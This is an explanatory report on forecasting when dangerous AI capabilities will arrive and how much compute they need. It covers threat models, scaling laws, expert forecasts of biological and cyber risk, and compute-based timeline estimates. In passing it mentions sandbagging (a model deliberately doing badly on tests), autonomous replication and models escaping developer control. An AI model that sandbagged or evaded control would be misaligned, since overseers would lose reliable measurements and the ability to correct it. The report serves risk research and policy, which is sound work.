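# Anticipating dangerous AI capabilities and the compute they need

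## What has to be known in advance

AI risk researchers who study dangerous capabilities try to work out, before anyone can use an AI system to cause severe harm, what that use would look like, how much computing power it would take, when it would become possible and how soon it would spread. They do this because defences such as vaccines, screening of DNA orders and overhauls of power companies' software take months or years to put in place, so a government that waits for the first attack will start too late.

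Because some forecasts are wrong, early measures can prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence can leave society unprepared. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call this the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 33 governments. They recommend the methods that engineers in nuclear safety and flight control use to study accidents that have not happened yet, and add that few people so far apply those methods to AI.

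### Dangerous capabilities and threat models

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would enable severe harm, through misuse or the model's own actions. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the examples of exploiting weaknesses in software, designing biological weapons and evading human control.

The definition covers only what the model can do. Whether harm follows depends on who has the model, what else they need and what obstacles they face. To assess this, an analyst writes a threat model, a step-by-step account of who would cause the harm, how, and which steps AI would make easier. Suppose an untrained person wants to black out a city. That person has to get into the power company's network, move from the office computers to the ones that control the grid, understand the equipment well enough to disable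 it, and stay unnoticed throughout. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps a great deal with getting into the network, but perhaps very little with understanding the equipment.

Once the steps are written out, an analyst knows which abilities to test for, and a defender can look for the step that is easiest to block, which may be one where AI doesn't help. Pilz and colleagues point out that controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders could stop someone from making a pathogen even if knowledge of how to make it were widespread.

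### Counting compute

Compute is computing power, and researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The totals are so large that they are written with powers of ten; 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. This count is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, an AI chip made by NVIDIA. Its rated speed is 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

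Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates by the research group Epoch that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP and that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. A hundred thousand A100 chips would need about a week for the GPT-4 run at full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a law firm blog's summary (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*) of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

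Each use of a finished model takes additional compute, called inference compute. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time) takes tens of thousands. Inference compute adds up across all users, and Amazon's cloud business has estimated that inference makes up 90% of its workload.

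Models from different years are hard to compare by raw operations because later ones use better algorithms. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much training compute the older methods would have needed for the same result. If a new method reaches a given error with half the operations, a training run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The correction depends on how "the same result" is measured, and Heim and Koessler note that researchers have not agreed on a measure.

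The link between compute and quality is the scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. When the size of the model and the amount of data grow in step with compute, a simple form is:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here L is the model's error (for a language model, its error in predicting the next word) and C is training compute. E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants estimated by the fit. Every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining removable error. As a made-up example, if α were 0.05, that fraction would be about 11%. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known fits for language models in 2020. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found a different shape two years later, but as Sastry and colleagues observe, the main conclusion still held after this correction, and error has continued to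 fall smoothly as compute increases.

### To create, to reproduce, to run

"The compute a dangerous use needs" may refer to any of three amounts, which can differ by orders of magnitude, so a single figure for it is misleading.

The largest of these amounts is usually the compute that the first developer needs to create the capability. Pilz and colleagues expect that developer to be one of the few companies with the biggest training budgets, though they allow that some dangerous capabilities may appear first in specialised models that need little compute. This amount determines when the capability arrives. Suppose an analyst concludes that a capability needs 100 times the compute of the largest training run to date. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in training runs has grown roughly fourfold a year since 2010, and at that rate a run of the required size would be possible after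 3.3 years (log 100 divided by log 4). If better algorithms also double what each operation achieves every year, effective compute grows eightfold a year and the wait drops to 2.2 years, though the 100-fold figure is by far the least certain number in both calculations.

Later developers can reproduce the capability for less, since chips become cheaper and training methods improve. Any estimate of the compute needed to reproduce it therefore has to specify a date. That compute determines how many other companies, states or groups could train such a model themselves in a given year.

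Someone who obtains a trained model needs only the compute to run it. A developer may publish the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download and change. A thief may also copy the parameters. In both cases the new owner avoids the cost of training, and Sastry and colleagues think a person with moderate expertise in machine learning could do the rest. The compute available to run the model also limits how many copies an attacker can use at once. More of this compute can partly make up for a weaker model, because generating many answers with a small model and choosing among them sometimes matches the performance of a larger one.

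The cost of training a model is therefore not a reliable barrier to misuse. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, at an hourly price they call rather optimistic. Few terrorist groups have that much to spend on chips, but they would not need the money if they could download the trained model.

### When a warning is useful

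The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, gives the name adaptation buffer to the time in which defenders know what is coming and attackers cannot yet do it. The buffer opens with a clear forecast of a dangerous capability or, failing that, with the first sight of it in a frontier model. It closes when the capability is widely available. Against it stands the defence lead time, the time a given defence takes from the decision to working protection. A warning is useful if

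adaptation buffer > defence lead time.

In a hypothetical example, researchers publish a convincing forecast in month 0 that models will soon be able to carry out a certain kind of attack. The first frontier model that can do it appears in month 10, and an open-weight model matches it in month 22. The defence takes 18 months to build.

```
Month                 0                   10              18      22          28
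Buffer from forecast  |===========================================|
Defence begun early   |-----------------------------------|
Buffer from sighting                      |=======================|
Defence begun late                        |-----------------------------------|
```

A government that acts on the forecast has its defence working in month 18, with four months to spare. If it waits until it can see the capability in a real model, the buffer is only 12 months and the same defence comes six months late. The condition also assumes that the government decides on the day of the warning, which is optimistic. Five months of debate after the forecast would delay the defence to month 23, a month after the attack became widely possible.

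Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: forecasting earlier and delaying the point at which everyone has the capability. Defensive work can shorten the lead time or reduce the harm directly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats such work as a strategy in its own right, which accepts that a capability will spread to some extent and aims to reduce the resulting damage. Lead times differ a great deal between defences. Stockpiling protective masks is mostly a matter of buying them, while Toner's other suggestions, such as retraining the operators of critical infrastructure and developing broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, take longer.

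Sometimes there is no buffer. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, a developer may overlook a dangerous capability that is discovered only after the model is widely available. Toner notes that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse. If the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, the first model with the capability is itself the threat, so the time others take to catch up offers no protection.

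### Why compute, and why it is not enough

Policy researchers chose compute as the quantity to watch in large part because it is convenient to track. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to count, while compute comes from physical chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues stress that very few companies make the most advanced chips. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can calculate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data before training starts, and has good reason to do so carefully when the run costs millions. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. Most importantly, compute correlates with capability, which is why the EU and, in a 2023 executive order, the United States attached obligations to models above a compute threshold.

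Researchers dispute how closely training compute tracks capability and risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute tracks error, error tracks capability and capability tracks risk, and they concede that every link is loose. The scaling law covers only the first link. An analyst can't use it to work out which tasks a model with a given error can do, and some abilities seem to arrive abruptly as models grow. Specialised models don't follow the pattern. AlphaFold 2, for example, reached superhuman performance at its one task with less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. Improvements after the main training run loosen the link further. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by as much as 5 to 20, while fine-tuning, one common kind, usually used around 1% of the original training compute. Sara Hooker, whose 2024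 critique they answer, doubts that training compute is a usable stand-in for risk at all. They reply that it should serve only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve closer testing. That is a reasonable defence of a legal threshold, but it is much less help to forecasters, who need to predict what those models will be able to do.

The other persistent difficulty is that the compute needed for any fixed capability falls each year, even as the compute behind the newest models rises. Toner therefore distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. People can follow the most advanced models by watching the biggest data centres, but the compute needed for a particular ability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox, falls until hardware that nobody monitors can supply it. Even an accurate estimate of the compute needed for a dangerous use therefore starts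 to become too high as soon as it is finished.

No one kind of evidence covers all of this. Specialists in biology or computer security can describe what a dangerous use would look like and will estimate when it could arrive. Researchers can estimate the compute needed to create a capability by calculation, and can check whether it appears at the predicted scale with experiments that extrapolate from small models. Tests of existing models show what the most capable ones can do now. They can also detect precursor capabilities, which are lesser abilities that tend to appear before the dangerous one, or measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. But the *Singapore Consensus* cautions that current tests cannot yet rule out a harmful capability. Measurements of how quickly open-weight models catch up help in estimating the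 compute needed to reproduce and to run a capability, and therefore when the buffer closes. All of this evidence concerns the left-hand side of the inequality. The evidence for the right-hand side, which is how long people take to decide and then to build, comes from past cases in which somebody gave a warning and from what governments and companies have done with warnings since.

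## Expert judgement about dangerous uses

The earliest evidence about an attack that is not yet possible comes from specialists' descriptions and estimates. A good description can help defenders even if its predicted date is wrong by years, as several such dates have been.

### From an actor to a test

A threat model starts with an actor and a goal. The analyst lists the steps the actor must take to reach the goal, finds the one that now stops them, identifies the ability that would get them past it, and chooses or builds a test for that ability. The analyst specifies the actor first because different actors fail at different steps of the same plan. A state intelligence service that wants to black out a city may already employ engineers who know how grid equipment works and may lack only the staff to prepare many attacks at once, while an untrained person is likely to fail at almost every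 step.

The table below gives made-up numbers for the untrained person's attempt. Each percentage is the chance that someone who has completed the steps above will complete the step in that row.

| Step | No AI | AI that finds software flaws | AI that also explains the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the power company's network | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Reach the computers that control the grid | 20% | 20% | 20% |
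| Understand the equipment well enough to disable it | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Avoid discovery until the end | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attempt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 40 |

The chances multiply, so making any one step ten times as likely to succeed makes the whole attempt ten times as likely to succeed. The equipment step has the most room to improve, because the chance of understanding the equipment can rise 100-fold before it reaches certainty, compared with 20-fold for the chance of getting into the network. A model that only raised the chance of understanding the equipment to 50% would raise the chance of the whole attempt succeeding from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 400. An analyst with these numbers would want to test whether a model can make sense of an unfamiliar industrial control system, perhaps a simulated one.

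A test can easily cover the wrong row. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes Cybench as a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, where competitors look for particular weaknesses in computer programs. A rising Cybench score is therefore good evidence of progress at getting into the network, but weak evidence of progress with the equipment.

Real threat models don't have such precise numbers. Attacks on power grids are rare, so an analyst has few cases for estimating these probabilities and has to ask specialists for them. The list of steps may also be wrong, since an attacker who can't complete one step may find a plan that doesn't need it.

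Once a test exists, a developer can commit to acting on its results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the developer choose a measurable sign of risk, such as a test score, and a measurable sign that its safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests they block. If the risk measure reaches a stated level, the safeguard measure must reach a stated level too, and if it can't, the developer pauses. The paper also recommends that developers use the threat model to justify both levels and include a safety margin, because a dangerous capability could arise unexpectedly.

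### Choosing which risks to track

No company can write a threat model for everything, so OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to set out which capabilities it tracks and how it responds to them. Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a capability if its risk is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A capability has to meet all five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Three areas met them: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put some less understood dangers into separate Research Categories, for which it was still working on threat models and tests. These dangers include autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without human help, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately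 does badly on a test.

The criteria make good sense for a company deciding which harms to prepare for. If a harm builds up slowly and can be undone, people can respond after they see it. Preparation matters most when responding afterwards would be too late, which is why the criteria include the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable".

The same criterion makes it easy to miss slow harms, and mass manipulation looks like one of them. No single piece of propaganda is a catastrophe, and the damage from a great deal of it would be gradual and hard to trace. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework had a category for persuasion, which the 2025 revision dropped. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that the company would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would watch for violations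 after release. In May 2026, harmful manipulation reappeared as a heading, next to loss of control, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). That document explains how OpenAI's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, and it still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach.

Requiring that a risk be measurable creates a different problem. A danger that nobody has built a test for does not qualify, and may therefore attract less of the work that would produce a test. The Research Categories reduce this problem, but sandbagging remains a hard case because a model that hides its abilities makes measurements of every other risk on the list unreliable.

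What "net new" excludes depends on how one interprets it. Criminals already send fraudulent emails, so a model that writes them adds no new kind of harm. The model might still qualify if a large fall in cost or a large rise in scale counts as new.

Requiring all five criteria also compounds the mistakes. If a truly dangerous capability had a 90% chance of passing each one independently, it would pass all five only 59% of the time.

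### Precursor capabilities

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose breaking each dangerous capability into smaller components and watching for those, so that developers have warning before the capability arrives. They work at Apollo Research, which studies whether models can deceive the people testing them. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines the components as "but for" skills, meaning skills without which a model could not perform the dangerous action.

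Pistillo and Stix order these skills from basic abilities up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards, and divide this range into zones. As a model moves into zones nearer the red line, those who know about it protect the information more tightly and prepare a stronger response. A company could also use each precursor as a tripwire in its own safety policy, and so act in several small steps instead of one large one at the end. A rough ordering for the blackout might start with spotting a familiar flaw in a short program, move on to finding an unknown flaw in a large one, and end with moving through a whole network without human help.

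The absence of a "but for" skill is much more informative than its presence. A model that lacks a skill the attack requires can't carry out the attack unless a human accomplice or another tool supplies what is missing. If the model has the skill, the attack may still be a month or ten years away. To serve as a warning, a precursor has to appear before the dangerous capability by a useful and fairly regular interval. Researchers can't deduce that interval by logic and have to measure it over successive generations of models. If both abilities arrive in the same model, the precursor gives no warning.

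### Risks that nobody has listed

Threat models, selection criteria and precursors all start from a danger that somebody has already thought of, and very few developers commit to looking for others. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. Their frameworks list categories such as cyber offence and biological weapons but have no process for noticing a danger outside them.

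Overall scores were low too. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many of the frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so it is unclear when even a well-known risk has become too large.

The grades cover written commitments, and a company may search for unknown dangers without having promised to. The graders checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. They also took their standard from a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had proposed with others. Still, most of the industry scored near zero, which is hard to attribute to strict grading.

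Their remedy is open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm without working from a list. Data on how people actually use models can also reveal unexpected uses, but only after the models are released. *The Singapore Consensus* includes this data among the materials for forecasting research.

### Forecasts of biological risk

Some specialists have put numbers and dates on the dangers they describe, and a few of these forecasts can now be checked. The largest such exercise on biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong results in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory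 biology.

The institute asked experts to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then described thirteen capabilities that language models might have by early 2026 and asked how each would change the estimate. The median expert initially put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models had certain of these capabilities. If the yearly risk stayed constant, such an epidemic would occur on average once every 330 years at the lower estimate and once every 67 years at the higher one.

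One of the conditions was that a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 279 questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments, and 172 of them require interpreting an image. Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the text-only questions and classes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

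Most participants expected no model to match the top team until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top-performing virologists. A second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably been met as well. A government that planned around the experts' date would have been at least five years late on this measure.

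The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is harder to interpret, because a conditional forecast need not be a causal one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates this known flaw with elections and the economy. An expert who hears that a model will match the virologists by early 2026 also learns that AI in general is progressing faster than expected. Part of the added risk may come from other effects of that progress rather than from help with troubleshooting.

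Later forecasters do not seem to have applied the higher figure either. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a separate study that began after August 2025, in which the median chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. A model had matched the virologists months earlier. The new question was if anything broader, since it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were a different group, so the comparison is loose, but if matching the virologists multiplied the risk by five, one would expect the new forecasts to be at least somewhat higher. Perhaps the new group gave the test less weight, or had not taken in the result. They also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a difference of at least a factor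 of 200.

The 2025 experts were more hopeful about defences. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI allowed half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their most capable models closed and hard to trick, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. No outcome has tested that estimate, but defenders can use it without knowing when AI will reach that capability.

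### A mistake in the other direction

Parry and her co-authors focused mainly on a laboratory trial. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from the summer of 2025, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

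| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models made no statistically significant difference. If the two groups were about equal in size, the result comes to five successes against four, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result is much harder to reconcile with the 27% that the median respondent expected. The virologists did worst despite knowing the work best, but there were only 17 of them, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

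Experts underestimated how well models would answer the virology questions and overestimated how useful they would be at the laboratory bench. These results are compatible, because someone can know why an experiment usually fails without having the manual skill to fix it, and a novice may not know what to ask. The weak point in a threat model is the assumption that performance on a test predicts performance on the step it stands for.

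The forecasters changed their estimates only a little after seeing the results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They also said that the risk of an outbreak would roughly double if models made success five times as likely in a repeat of the trial.

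### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of scores on standard tests are more common and easier to check. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts in 2021 badly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Forecasts in a follow-up contest for 2023 were again too low.

The pattern has continued on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel of scientists, industry and policy specialists and superforecasters. In late 2025 the panel predicted the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The forecast was too low, but the score was measured on very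 few problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the best 80% time horizon that AI models would reach by the end of the year. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end predictions of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the testing organisation METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record had risen by 1.6 hours in 18 days, compared with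 the 1.9 hours that the median expert predicted by the end of the year.

People who follow AI closely have done better. The AI Digest surveyed 421 people, many of them early in AI careers and worried about catastrophe, and asked them to predict AI results on five tests at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the outcomes.

| Test | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
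| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact and one was too high. The largest miss was on Cybench, the test most directly related to a dangerous use. Epoch AI's analyst guessed at two causes from the forecasters' written explanations. Some forecasters judged the test hard and did not extend its existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because they might invite scrutiny. Better knowledge of AI would not have prevented this second mistake, which was about how companies behave.

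The same people predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels during 2025. They gave a 60% chance to a rise in the cybersecurity risk level and 65% to a rise in the model autonomy level, and both happened. They gave a 30% chance to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which also happened. One surprise at 30% is weak evidence of bad judgement, since events with that probability should occur three times in ten. The levels are OpenAI's own classifications, not observed harms. Nobody could score the question on persuasion because OpenAI had removed that category.

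### Which way the errors run

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of progress and found most too slow. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In the most striking case, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. An AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take years.

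Benjamin Todd includes his own forecasts and gives two reasons why they were too low. Progress sped up in 2024, and he had assumed it might fall back towards the older, slower trend. He had also added percentage points when he should have multiplied. For example, if a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, the same pace would later take it from 10% to 20%, but adding two points would give a forecast of only 12%.

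If, as his first reason suggests, a single speed-up made all the recent forecasts too low, ten wrong forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Forecasters who now correct for that speed-up will predict advances too early if progress slows.

Some forecasts have already predicted faster change than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, described very rapid progress leading to superhuman AI during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's creators (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measured progress in 2025 had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to about 75% after more data arrived in July 2026. At the 65% rate, the takeoff they had predicted for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Digest's forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's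 most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. However, they underestimated the combined annual revenue of three leading AI companies, predicting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion.

Experts have tended to predict that models will reach given test scores later than they do, but the one good laboratory comparison found an error the other way. A defender should therefore treat the median forecast date for a test score as probably too late, without assuming that an attack becomes possible on the day a model passes the test. These corrections do not cancel out, because the first applies to when a model will reach the score and the second to how soon an attack becomes possible after that.

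Forecasts of general AI are less helpful because nobody can check them yet, and they have moved in both directions. The community median on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved later for a time and stood at 2033 in February 2026, according to *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions. That reversal was small compared with the longer trend, in which expert medians fell from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years, according to the same scorecard. A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 2050, on the condition that general AI arrives this century. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance, which implies only about a 40% chance of general AI by 2050. Much of the gap between the Metaculus and institute forecasts may come from their definitions. The institute's definition requires a system to beat the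 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that answers to such surveys change substantially with the wording, that respondents may be unusually optimistic about their field, and that no expert has a track record on the question. A model could help with a dangerous task long before it met any of these definitions, so even a reliable date for general AI would not establish when a defence needs to be ready.

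## Calculating the compute a dangerous use would need

An expert who predicts when a dangerous capability will arrive has to combine several guesses. A calculation separates them into how much compute the use needs, how large the biggest training runs are now, and how fast the gap between the two is closing. If one of these numbers is wrong, an analyst can replace it and keep the rest.

Researchers have estimated the compute a dangerous use would need by extrapolating scaling laws, by comparing the use with existing specialised models, and by adding up the compute needed to automate attacks that people have already carried out. Their estimates range from about 10^18 to about 10^35 operations. They differ partly because the lowest figure is for running a model and the highest is for training one, and partly because the tasks vary greatly in difficulty.

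### An upper bound from scaling laws

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) propose a way to infer what a language model can do from the error that a scaling law predicts. Epoch AI, the research group where both worked, calls it the direct approach.

They assume that if an expert judge can't tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent as the human. They then ask how much of the work the judge has to see before being confident who produced it. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from another grandmaster. Almost all games are shorter than that, so the program probably plays at least about as well as a grandmaster.

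For a language model, the calculation starts with the scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022. When model size and data grow in the best proportion, their constants give

L(C) − E ≈ 1,070 / C^0.1535

for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The left-hand side is the error that more compute could still remove. It is also the average evidence that each token gives to an ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely the human and the model are to write any given text.

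The judge starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence, which is odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. The judge stops at the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average evidence for the right answer at the stopping point is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. Dividing this by the evidence per token gives the number of tokens an ideal judge has to read.

Human judges need more text than that. Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the ideal judge's number by a slowdown factor, for which a poll of Epoch staff gave a median of 53:

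tokens a human judge needs ≈ 53 × 1.76 / (L(C) − E)

The last input is the length at which the model counts as good enough. The staff's estimates centre on about 21,000 tokens, nearly four times the length of a typical scientific paper. At 10^35 FLOP the removable error is about 0.0045, so an ideal judge needs about 390 tokens and a human judge about 20,500. The human judge's figure is close to the staff's 21,000, which is why the compute estimate is 10^35 FLOP, five billion times the training compute of GPT-4.

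The result is an upper bound because a model can be very good at a task without imitating people. A Go program can beat every human with moves that no human would play. Developers may also find a way to get good scientific work out of a model with less compute than it would take to train it to copy scientists. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, an online post about the same method, describes the result as a limit on how hard it is to train a model that can think reliably over long sequences. A model that matched scientists in general would match virologists too, so 10^35 FLOP is also an upper bound for expert advice on pathogens. That narrower ability should take less compute.

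The bound is only as reliable as its inputs, and small changes in them change it enormously. The next table keeps the slowdown factor at 53 and varies only the length.

| Length over which the model must pass as an expert | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens (a long email) | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 5,600 tokens (a typical scientific paper) | 2 × 10^31 FLOP |
| 21,000 tokens (centre of the estimates) | 10^35 FLOP |
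| 222,000 tokens (top of the 80% range) | 5 × 10^41 FLOP |

Doubling the length multiplies the compute by about 90, and halving the slowdown factor has the same effect. Nobody has good data on the slowdown factor, and the staff's estimates ranged from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th.

The scaling law is also uncertain. Its exponents are 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, and Epoch AI gives each a standard deviation of 0.05. Raising both by one standard deviation, with everything else fixed, lowers the requirement from 10^35 to about 10^30 FLOP, while lowering both by the same amount raises it to almost 10^42. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for AI's future, notes that Epoch's researchers found inconsistencies in the data behind the 2022 fit when they tried to replicate it in 2024.

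The training run that the bound describes would also need more text than exists. With the most efficient balance of model size and training data, a run of 10^35 FLOP uses about 4 × 10^18 tokens. Eight billion people each writing 10,000 words a day would need about a century to produce that much.

Barnett and Besiroglu call their estimate highly speculative and suggest experiments that would narrow it. In one, volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. Researchers could then measure the slowdown factor by comparing how much text the volunteers and the ideal judge needed. In another, researchers would apply the method to chess and Go and compare its predictions with the compute that developers needed to build systems that mastered those games.

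### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known earlier calculation is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. The question has no single answer, so she weighted six possible answers, which are listed in Epoch AI's summary of the report.

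| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
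| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

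Barnett and Besiroglu object that the anchors span more than 20 orders of magnitude once their uncertainty is included, and that nobody can test them, because they predict no milestone before human-level AI. Researchers could in principle test the direct approach on any task in which a model produces its output step by step. But the table of lengths shows that the direct approach's estimates span almost as wide a range.

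The weighted average of Cotra's exponents is about 34.8, close to the direct approach's 35. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both calculations use scaling laws and depend on numbers chosen by judgement.

### From an amount of compute to a date

If training runs grow and algorithms improve at steady rates, the wait until developers can meet a compute requirement is

years = ln(compute needed / largest run today) / ln(yearly fall in need × yearly growth of runs)

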